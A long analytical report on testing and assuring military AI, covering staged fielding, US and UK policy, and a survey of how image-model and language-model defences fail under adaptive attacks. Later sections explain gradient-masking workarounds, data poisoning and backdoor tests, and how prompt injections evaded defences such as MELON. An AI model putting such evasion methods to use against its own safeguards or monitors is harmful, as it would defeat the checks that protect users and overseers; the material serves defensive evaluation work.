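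A weapon is not unlawful merely because an enemy can fool it, since enemies fool human gunners too. But if testers find that common battlefield tricks often make the weapon attack civilians, lawyers might approve it only for places without civilians, such as the open sea. They cannot set such a limit without results from tests that use these tricks.

Wood and Hamilton observe that the legal review, the senior approvals and ordinary testing all draw on the same evidence. Skipping attack tests therefore weakens all three. They also recognise that this evidence is hard to keep up to date, because small changes in training can shift a model's behaviour and testing one version can take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to review models during development and find faults before engineers build further versions on top of them.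 The advisers would have no oversight role, and companies would decide how far to use them, so the military would still need independent tests.

### Kane and Chaudhry on the 30-day target

In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry criticised the 30-day target, arguing that a military gains an advantage over rivals by using AI widely rather than by fielding the newest model first. On that view, a deadline that leaves operators distrusting a model defeats its own purpose. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but he and Kane support much of the Pentagon's removal of barriers and call it long overdue.

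They object most strongly to the Pentagon's reliance on suppliers to assess their own products. In the latest public results for Maven, from 2024, it correctly identified 60 per cent of objects in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven may well have improved since then, but nobody outside the programme can say by how much. A new comparison of the same kind would show whether the software had caught up on ordinary images, but not whether an enemy could fool it more easily than a human analyst.

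Kane and Chaudhry write that the June memorandum mandated deployment of new models within a month, but the text the White House published contains no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's January strategy. The White House also told defence and intelligence leaders to submit standard test methods within 120 days, but Kane and Chaudhry are still right that no office has to provide assurance.

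Kane and Chaudhry want provisional security authorisation to become the default for models that change often, with continuous monitoring afterwards. But they would not relax the separate evaluation of what a model can do. They write that a model "has no business in a targeting cell" if it has never shown its accuracy against human analysts.

They would accept only an evaluation independent of the supplier. Universities and federally funded research centres would compare each model with human analysts on classified operational data. They would also try prompt injection, check for invented facts and measure how carefully operators review outputs at combat speed. They would repeat the adversarial tests for every new version. The list omits poisoned training data and vehicles painted to deceive the model, so a model could pass and still have the weaknesses that matter most in target recognition.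 The plan also sets no pass mark or time limit. The authors say it would not slow the Pentagon's leading AI projects, but that depends on testers finishing with each version before the next arrives, using methods that the authors admit barely exist.

### Whether testing becomes a veto

Supporters of early fielding reply that a demand for attack tests can delay deployment indefinitely. Testers can never show that no attack will succeed, so a cautious official can always ask for another test, and each new version gives that official a reason to restart testing. Incentives also favour delay, because people notice when an approved system fails but seldom trace a soldier's death to a system that never arrived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that treating AI as a technology that needs more research, rather than wide adoption,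 will impede its use.

Hegseth made a similar complaint in May 2025, when he cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office by more than half. He said the office hindered the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". Even Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who values the office's work, called it "burdensome" and said its scope had grown over the years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

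Evidence for the fear of a veto is limited. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 that no part of the department had ever triggered the directive's full review. The review had therefore blocked nothing, though it may have discouraged some offices from proposing weapons that would need it. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision replaced a vague process with a clear procedure and added no major new limits. One of them, Michael Klare, thought it was meant to tell commanders and project managers that they could go ahead.

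The Pentagon can also field a system despite a poor report from the test office. In 2000 the office found the V-22 Osprey aircraft not operationally suitable, but the Pentagon kept flying it. The Osprey eventually killed 64 service members, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in *Warren to Hegseth* (2025). Warren does not show that the faults the testers found caused all those deaths. She also credits the office's tests of mine-resistant vehicles, which troops needed urgently, with helping to save more than 2,000 American lives. Both cases support independent testing, but neither involved an enemy deceiving an AI system.

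Few advocates of testing before fielding ask for proof that a system is invulnerable. Directive 3000.09 calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and states that this does not mean never engaging targets. The 2021 commission wanted testing to continue through deployment, with monitoring during use. Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August 2026, urges the Pentagon to accept more operational risk and to modernise testing rather than eliminate it.

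None of them specifies how much resistance to attack is enough, so they only partly answer the charge of an open-ended veto. Officials could address this by agreeing on the threat model, the red team's time and the pass mark before testing begins. A system that passed would go to the troops even if testers could think of further attacks. Test professionals are used to working within such limits. Greg Zacharias, the test office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said that its staff helped the services to plan a sample of flight tests "without breaking the budget".

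## The case for fielding in stages while testing continues

The same AI software might sort old photographs or propose targets, and a mistake does far more harm when it is proposing targets. Supporters of staged fielding would therefore let troops use it early to sort photographs, and test it further before letting it propose targets. This reduces the conflict between fielding quickly and testing thoroughly, because the hardest tests delay only the most dangerous uses.

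Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, led Project Maven and later the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The centre's first projects under him included predicting when helicopters would need maintenance and mapping wildfires for relief workers, neither of which involved choosing targets. In *Safe and Effective*, a 2025 CNAS report, Josh Wallin argues for reforming how the Pentagon tests AI and autonomous systems.

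How much harm a recogniser's errors do depends on how it is used. In an invented example, a recogniser searches 10,020 pictures, 20 of missile launchers and 10,000 of civilian lorries. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers, so it flags 18 launchers and 100 lorries. An analyst looking for old pictures of launchers now has 118 to check instead of 10,020. If a targeting cell received the same list, 85 per cent of the suggested targets would be civilian lorries.

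### How claims-based assurance works

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose using claims-based assurance to organise such decisions. Most of them worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Under this method, developers state what people need to believe about a system before relying on it, then assemble an argument and evidence that it is true. The main claim is always that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will do its job without unacceptable risk.

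If each use counts as a separate scope with its own claim, staged fielding follows from the framework in five steps, although the framework contains no instruction to begin with low-risk uses.

1. **State the claim.** It names the use, the conditions and the threat model. Nobody can test the claim that a tool is robust. Testers can check whether it finds at least 80 per cent of launchers in daylight drone pictures when crews have disguised them with materials they would normally carry.
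2. **List the evidence.** Before testing starts, the developers record what evidence the claim needs and who will judge it. Otherwise they may be tempted to lower the standard once they have seen the results.
3. **Release the system for a low-risk use.** Reviewers must first accept the claim for that use.
4. **Monitor it.** The unit tracks errors, changes in the incoming data and complaints from operators.
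5. **Widen or withdraw.** A riskier use needs a new claim and new evidence. Kapusta and colleagues also want a reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

Kapusta and colleagues expect to save time mainly by making the requirements clear and consistent. Separate offices now review a system's cyber security, safety and legality, and developers may have to repeat tests for each. This division can also leave weaknesses that no office checks for. For example, penetration testers may examine the software without trying altered images, while a safety board may check a robot's mechanical parts but not what a false sensor feed could make it do.

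How much time the method would save is unknown. The framework does not specify pass marks or who should do each job. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial on a real programme and acknowledge that the framework needs more detail for practical use.

### From archive pictures to suggested targets

For example, a tool that labels vehicles in aerial pictures might first be used to sort an archive. The first claim about it is that analysts find what they want faster and that no label reaches a targeting system. An enemy cannot change how a vehicle looks in a picture already taken, so disguise matters little at this stage. Poisoning matters more, especially if developers will later retrain the tool on the archive.

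The red team therefore plants altered pictures in a copy of the training data and records whether the developers' checks find them. If the checks fail, the team tests whether monitoring detects the resulting backdoor. It also attacks the model in the laboratory with full knowledge of its design, which gives an early estimate of robust accuracy. Once the tool is in use, analysts regularly relabel a random sample of pictures, including some that the tool marked as empty, because only those reveal what it misses.

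In the second stage, the tool marks places in new drone imagery for an analyst to examine. The enemy now gains by hiding from the tool, so the red team needs real vehicles, real cameras and disguises designed to beat this model. Analysts should also search the same imagery without the tool, because it can make a unit worse at finding launchers if analysts stop looking at the places it leaves unmarked.

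Monitoring can catch some attacks at this stage. Suppose 20 launchers appear in the imagery each day and the tool normally misses two. Analysts also search a random 5 per cent of the unmarked imagery and recognise any launcher in it, so they find a missed launcher about once every ten days. If the enemy adopts a disguise that cuts the tool's detection rate from 90 to 20 per cent, the tool will miss 16 launchers a day and the analysts will find about four in five days, which is a clear warning. An enemy who saves the disguise for the first day of an offensive gives much less warning, because the analysts have only a 56 per cent chance of finding any of the 16 that day. Monitoring therefore can't replace the red team's work before release.

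In the third stage, the tool suggests targets. An enemy might want the tool to label an ambulance as a launcher, so that its opponent kills civilians, or to label decoys as real targets, so that its opponent fires expensive missiles at them. The red team has to test whether it can cause a particular wrong label, which is usually harder than causing just any mistake.

Testers also have to attack the tool and its human reviewers together. If a deception fools the tool in 20 per cent of attempts and reviewers stop three-quarters of the resulting false suggestions, 5 per cent of attempts end with an approved strike on the wrong object. But reviewers who stop three-quarters of ordinary mistakes may do worse against a picture designed to deceive them. Testers should therefore measure directly how often attacks get past both the tool and the reviewers, with reviewers working at wartime speed.

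The unit should also agree in advance on what would send the tool back a stage, such as a rise in missed launchers, a major retraining or the loss of a drone carrying a copy of the model. It has to keep practising its older methods, because such a rule is hard to apply if the unit cannot go back to them.

Success in one stage is weak evidence of success in the next. Two years of reliable archive work would show almost nothing about how well the tool resists disguise, because nobody would have had a reason to disguise anything from it. Early release can also give an enemy more time to steal or study the model.

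Staging also helps least with target suggestions, which may be the use commanders want most. Analysts get the archive tool early, but commanders get target suggestions sooner than under a test-first rule only if testers use the extra months well. In the Iran campaign, much of AI's value lay in producing targets quickly. Officials could partly meet this need by introducing AI in stages by location as well as by task. They might first allow target suggestions against warships far from civilian shipping, which would require a narrower set of tests than suggestions in a city.

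### What auditors found about late testing

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published in December 2025, is the main evidence that the order of testing affects how quickly weapons are delivered. Earlier that year, GAO had found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programme officials often blame delays on problems that emerge in testing, but GAO calls testing "the canary in the coal mine". Managers start with optimistic plans, and tests late in development reveal faults that were there all along.

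GAO compared the Pentagon's rules with the practices of leading companies, which design, test and consult users in repeated cycles to work towards a minimum viable product, a first version useful enough to release and improve later. These companies also use digital twins, virtual copies of a product, to try out changes before building them. A digital twin of a drone could let a red team try thousands of vehicle disguises in simulation and take only the most promising to a test range, provided the simulated camera responds to paint and light as the real one does.

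The Pentagon's rules for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but its rules for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely lacked them.

In 12 of its 13 recommendations, GAO asks the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy to make the same three changes. GAO says testers should help shape a programme's acquisition strategy, tests should run in repeated cycles using digital twins, and test plans should include agreements for getting continuing feedback from users. In the thirteenth, GAO asks the Department of Defense to put the testers' role into its acquisition rules as well.

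The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, including all three for the Army, and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the one on user feedback and planned instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning teams. According to GAO, all 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, with most of the promised changes due between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

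These findings support early and repeated testing, but they concern weapons in general. The companies that GAO studied also had customers who wanted the product to work, so a military that copies their methods would need to add a red team to each cycle. Hegseth's acquisition memorandum of November 2025 could strengthen or weaken testing, because it orders both a more adaptable approach to testing and less oversight of it. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess the memorandum.

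### Speed and assurance in the June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence agencies both to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. Agencies that field AI in stages need this ability after release.

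The memorandum covers deception less thoroughly. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions, and does not mention an opponent who searches for the worst case. It mentions adversarial attacks only in its definition of incident response. Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system they depend on. A contract can bind a supplier, but it cannot stop an enemy from painting a vehicle to fool the system.

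The memorandum required officials to produce a plan for computing resources by 3 September, which should include an AI test range for national security if money was available. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October. The agencies also had until 3 October to revise their procurement processes so that new models arrive faster.

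By early December, neither the test methods nor a plan for the range had been made public. Officials may have met both deadlines anyway, because two White House officials review the methods before any publication, and parts may be classified. But secrecy limits the methods' usefulness, since companies cannot easily prepare a model for tests they have not seen. The memorandum also does not require agencies to hold back a new model until the methods are ready.

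Experts have read the memorandum in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance". In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, in the same article, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. The disagreement is understandable, because the memorandum does not say which goal takes priority when a model is ready before its tests are finished. Staged fielding would resolve this by limiting the model's use until the tests are done.

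### Britain's rules on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence has made more of this compulsory. Its Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is a directive that defence organisations must follow, whereas the American framework is only a proposal. JSP 936 puts into practice principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The organisations that want the systems also appoint the Responsible AI Senior Officers who oversee them, so the arrangement depends heavily on those officers' willingness to refuse.

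British experience with safety cases, which are also structured arguments backed by evidence, shows how this can go wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, but people had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and the work became a paperwork exercise. He also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for failing to do its job properly.

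People could easily make the same assumption about an AI tool that has worked well in an archive for two years. The reviewers of an assurance case should therefore include people whose job is to try to prove its claim false. A red team can do this by attacking both the system and the argument.

### Whether the stages would survive pressure

Critics of staged fielding expect the stages to weaken over time. They argue that once a unit relies on a tool, commanders will want to use it for more, and an official who insists on another test will look like an obstacle. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a related worry a week after NSPM-11, when he asked Hegseth what would offset the risks if a revised Directive 3000.09 shortened testing.

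The Pentagon's recent record supports the critics. In October 2026 GAO reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April, according to Oliverio. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. A safeguard can lapse without being abolished if the people responsible for it are busy with something else. The same GAO report found that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

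Supporters can reply that a permission should expire unless someone renews it. An authority to operate on a military network can already carry an expiry date, and a permission to use a model for a particular task could too. If the reviewers were too busy to meet, the tool would return to its previous, safer use. This would protect against neglect, though a determined leader could still order an extension. Congress could make that harder by writing the stages into law. Nguyen wants lawmakers to write the memorandum's assurance mechanisms into law and to fund independent evaluation.

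Officials face the same pressure to deploy early when there is a single test before fielding, and if they waive it, they remove the whole safeguard. With stages, they can refuse the next use and keep the current one, which is easier than blocking an entire programme. Withdrawing a use that troops already depend on is much harder, so the decisions to expand use matter most.

### Whether low-risk tools stay in low-risk uses

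A tool can also move into more dangerous work without passing through the stages. Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts cope with the volume of drone video. When Google's part became public the following year, the company said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". By 2026 Maven was proposing targets in Iran. The military wanted this growth and had years to test for it, but it has not published what adversarial tests, if any, it ran for each expansion.

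Drift can also happen without anyone deciding on it. An analyst might copy a label from the archive tool into a database, and months later a targeting program might use the entry as fact. The outdated map entry for the school in Minab may have reached the target list in a similar way. An archive is a low-risk use only if its contents aren't used for targeting.

Supporters reply that developers can build limits into the system. Each label could carry a record of the uses officials have approved, and targeting software could reject any label without the right approval. Kapusta and colleagues ask developers to document foreseeable misuse at the start, so developers could plan for this kind of copying. Auditors could regularly check for labels in places where they should not be. These measures would not stop a hurried officer from retyping coordinates, but they would make drift less common and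 easier to trace.

These limits suit a tool that does one job. A language model is harder to confine, because an officer can ask it to summarise old reports and then, in the same window, ask which building to strike. Developers could deny the model access to targeting data, or have a second program block such questions. An attacker may get round that program with reworded or hidden instructions, so the red team has to test these restrictions as well as the model's performance in each use.

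## Do defences hold when attackers adapt to them?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial inputs, but only a handful have lived up to their developers' claims, according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). Most of the others looked strong because their developers tested them with weak attacks. A military that trusts a developer's own score may therefore field a system that an enemy can easily fool. But the same record also complicates the case for waiting for a system that resists attack, because for some kinds of attack nobody knows how to build one.

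### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

When an attack fails, either the model resists it or the attack has missed a weakness, and the robust accuracy doesn't show which. A common reason for a miss is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the information that the attack uses to search for inputs that fool the model.

Most attacks on image models use the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker's program calculates the gradient, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats both steps, often hundreds of times.

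The tank classifier described earlier gave a photograph of a tank a score of 0.6, which an attacker could lower to −0.4 by changing each pixel by 0.01. Suppose the developers defend it with a cleaning step that hides the slope by rounding every pixel's brightness to the nearest hundredth. A tiny change to a pixel now almost always disappears in the rounding, so the score stays the same and the slope is zero. The attack program finds no direction in which to change the pixels, so it stops, and the developers record that the attack failed.

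The weakness remains because a change of a full 0.01 moves each pixel to the next level, and 10,000 such changes still lower the score by 1.0. To find the right changes, the attacker calculates the slopes as if there were no rounding step, then tests the altered photograph on the complete system.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) turned this idea into a general method and identified two other ways defences spoil the gradient. Some defences add randomness, so the gradient points in a different direction each time, but an attacker can average the gradients over many random draws. Others pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. An attacker can often restate the problem in a form that avoids those rounds.

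Testers can look for signs that an attack is too weak to test a defence. An attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture, so any failure means the attack is not working properly. Other warning signs are that random guessing finds adversarial inputs that the slope-following attack missed, or that an attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can.

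### Re-evaluations from 2018 to 2024

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that they resisted white-box attackers, who in this study knew the model and the defence but not the random numbers the defence would draw. None of the defences came with a mathematical guarantee. Before any attack, standard models for the study's image collections classified 78 to 99 per cent of pictures correctly.

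Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks beat six of them completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to zero for four and to 5, 9 and 55 per cent for the others. These figures are for each defence alone, although some developers had recommended combining theirs with adversarial training. The other two defences used adversarial training. The better of them kept 47 per cent accuracy, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

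Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017 but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and, with white-box knowledge of each, beat them all. In most cases they reduced accuracy to that of a model without the defence. The developers had often tested with an attack that had beaten an older defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The developers of 12 defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

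Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. They also found that adding a defence to adversarial training can do harm, since several developers had combined the two and many of the combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone. A model trained against an attack that cannot find its weaknesses does not learn to resist a better attack.

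In 2022 Zimmermann and his co-authors published a way to test the attack itself. Testers keep most of the defended model but replace its last layer with one trained to give a different answer for certain slightly altered copies of a picture. This guarantees that an adversarial input exists within the permitted limit on alterations. If the attack cannot find one, its failure against the original model is little evidence that the model is robust. The National Academies apply the same logic in proposing to plant a backdoor and see whether monitoring detects it.

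The attacks originally used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The test can show that an evaluation is unreliable, but it can't prove that a defence works, because an attack that passes may still be too weak to reveal the defence's flaws.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, shows how far a score can fall. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the answers from several layers of the model. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four standard attacks. They also pointed out that attacks on the model produced recognisable shapes, as often happens with models that really are robust. For example, cat-like features appeared when the attacker wanted the answer "cat".

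In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked the defence with full knowledge of its design. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as ships and horses, the defence had kept 62 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. Running a standard attack for longer reduced this to 54 per cent. The defence's rule for combining answers masked the gradient that the attack relied on, so the researchers created altered images using a version that simply averaged the answers. Those images reduced the original defence's accuracy to 33 per cent. Averaging over the defence's randomness and tuning the attack further reduced it to 11 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy fell from 48 to 14 per cent.

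Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attack, and the planted-weakness test would have given a warning, because the original attack passed it only 60 per cent of the time. But an error in the first version of their report allowed changes up to ten times larger than the agreed limit, which made the defence look worse than it was. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program.

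### Newer defences for image models

Many recent defences clean the input by rebuilding it with a diffusion model, a program that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clear ones. The two versions of one such defence, CLIPure, had reported accuracies under attack of 91.1 and 88.0 per cent. When Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, corrected the attack used to test them, both accuracies fell to zero.

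CLIPure cleans a picture by adjusting it repeatedly. The adjustments change when the attacker changes the picture, but the original attack treated them as fixed and so used the wrong gradient. A default setting in a widely used programming library causes this error, so developers can mask gradients without intending to.

Memory limits cause a similar problem. Calculating the exact slope through a long cleaning process means storing every intermediate picture, so many researchers have used approximations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) saved memory by recalculating the steps when needed. Attacks using exact slopes reduced the accuracy of a well-known diffusion defence to 42.75 per cent, compared with the 70.64 per cent its developers had reported. They reduced the accuracy of a different kind of cleaning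 defence to about 6 per cent.

Du and her co-authors also found that an earlier study had overstated an attack's strength by counting it as successful as soon as the defence failed in one random run. That study reported that the attack cut the diffusion defence's accuracy to 46.88 per cent. When Du's team checked the attack over 50 random runs for each picture, the accuracy was 61.57 per cent.

*TARO* also proposes a new cleaning defence, which scored about 88 per cent against an attack that used an approximate slope. Wesego and Rooshenas also tested it on 128 pictures with an attack that followed the whole cleaning process. The basic version scored 71 per cent, and a version that also used a model of typical attacks scored 87.5 per cent. The higher score would beat every adversarially trained model on the main public leaderboard, but it comes from the defence's own developers and a small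 sample. An outside team would need to attack the defence before a military relied on it.

Secrecy helps a defender somewhat. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that browse shopping websites, using images designed to mislead them. When the attacker did not know which step the agent used to clean the images, the agent's accuracy was 40.0 per cent with compression and 39.6 per cent with added noise, so it still failed more often than it succeeded. When the attacker knew, accuracy fell to 8.3 and 12.1 per cent respectively. The test covered only 60 web pages, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

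In a model inversion attack, someone reconstructs pictures that resemble a model's training data, which for a military could include classified imagery. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that recent privacy defences also looked effective partly because researchers kept testing them with fixed attacks. Attacks with simple adaptations recovered substantially more information.

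### What a mathematical guarantee covers

A failed attack shows only that one attacker did not find a weakness. Certified defences offer proof instead. One such defence, randomised smoothing, labels many noisy copies of a picture and chooses the most common label.

The guarantee works because the noise blurs the difference between the original picture and the attacker's version. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, most of the noisy copies that the model receives could equally have come from the original, so the vote can't shift very far. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies receives the top label. A change of total size r can lower that share at most to

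Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The label is safe as long as its share stays above one half, so the largest change that the guarantee covers, known as the certified radius, is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise of 0.5 and a top-label share of 99 per cent, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of size 0.5 could lower the share to 91 per cent, a change of 1.0 to 63 per cent, and a change of 1.16 to 50 per cent, where the guarantee ends.

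That radius covers only small changes to a picture. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change of 1.16 equally across them, each value moves by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If the attacker concentrates the change, the guarantee covers moving one value from its minimum to its maximum, but not moving two values that far.

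A visible patch is far outside this limit. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5 per cent of the picture. If it changes each value by half the brightness range, the total change is about 43, or 37 times the certified radius. The protection is limited even against subtle attacks, because certified radii are typically smaller than changes too slight for people to see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

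Developers can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but this makes the model less able to recognise anything. They can also classify more copies. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, developers can be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 99.3 per cent of all possible noisy copies would receive it too, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies the radius grows to 1.90, so a hundred times as much computing extends the guarantee by about half. Even with 1,000 copies per frame, a drone that processes 30 frames a second would have to classify 30,000 copies a second.

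A guarantee is still useful to testers because it gives a lower bound on a system's accuracy against the worst attack within the stated limit, while robust accuracy gives an upper bound. The lower bound is the share of pictures that the system labels correctly with a guarantee, and it holds however attackers within that limit adapt. But a guarantee does not make a label correct, and a model that confidently labels an ambulance as a missile launcher can have a certified radius around that mistake.

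### Defences for language models

Developers of language models repeated many of the testing mistakes that image researchers had made. They usually tested their defences against a fixed list of known malicious prompts, or against an automatic attack that nobody had adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

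The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a malicious text, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used that result to choose the next attempt. Some used a second language model to write the proposals. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
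| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction tuned to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% each |
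| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 95% |

The team tested different defences on different sets of tasks, so the table cannot be used to rank them. It does show how misleading the earlier tests were. Known attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 per cent of the time, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent.

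Training on examples failed because a model that has learned to resist a fixed collection of attacks may still fall for a new one, a problem familiar from image models. Many successful injections were hard to detect because they looked like routine office messages, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

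MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the task once normally and once with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. Attackers who didn't know how MELON worked succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Once they knew, they wrote injections that took effect only in the normal run, and succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

The human contestants were more successful attackers than the automated search. In a direct comparison on some of the tasks, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the contestants between them beat every task. A military that tests its language models only with automated tools could therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find.

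These rates probably overstate how often an enemy could succeed on a first attempt. The attackers had plenty of computing power and could usually try again after seeing a result, and the team did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Someone who plants a sentence in a document that an intelligence unit might capture may get one try and never learn what happened. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the models that militaries use now. But a new model's low score against last year's prompts is no better evidence of security than those earlier scores were.

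### What has improved and what it costs

Adversarial training has made steady progress on small pictures. The best defence in the 2018 re-evaluation kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel value by about 3 per cent of its range. The best model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, now keeps 75.28 per cent under almost the same limit, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The best scores are lower on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories (62.12 per cent, with changes half that size), and on CIFAR-100 (44.78 per cent). A recogniser that must tell many similar vehicles apart may be closer to these harder cases.

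Even these scores may be too high. RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack, which does not adapt to each defence. The leading models use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that removes small variations in a model's internal values after training. *MeanSparse* reports that an attack designed for this method reduced its benefit but did not eliminate it. A small model that scored 51.56 per cent without the method scored 53.56 or 55.26 per cent with it, depending on the setting.

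A single score also doesn't show how quickly a model fails as attacks get stronger. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models at different limits on the changes an attacker could make. All ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking when the limit changed. A buyer who knows only the score at one limit could choose the model that does worse against the changes an enemy is likely to make.

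The main drawback of robust models is that they make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6 per cent of them right, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many errors. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8 and 91.0 per cent. Part of the gap comes from differences in design and training data. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design, the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

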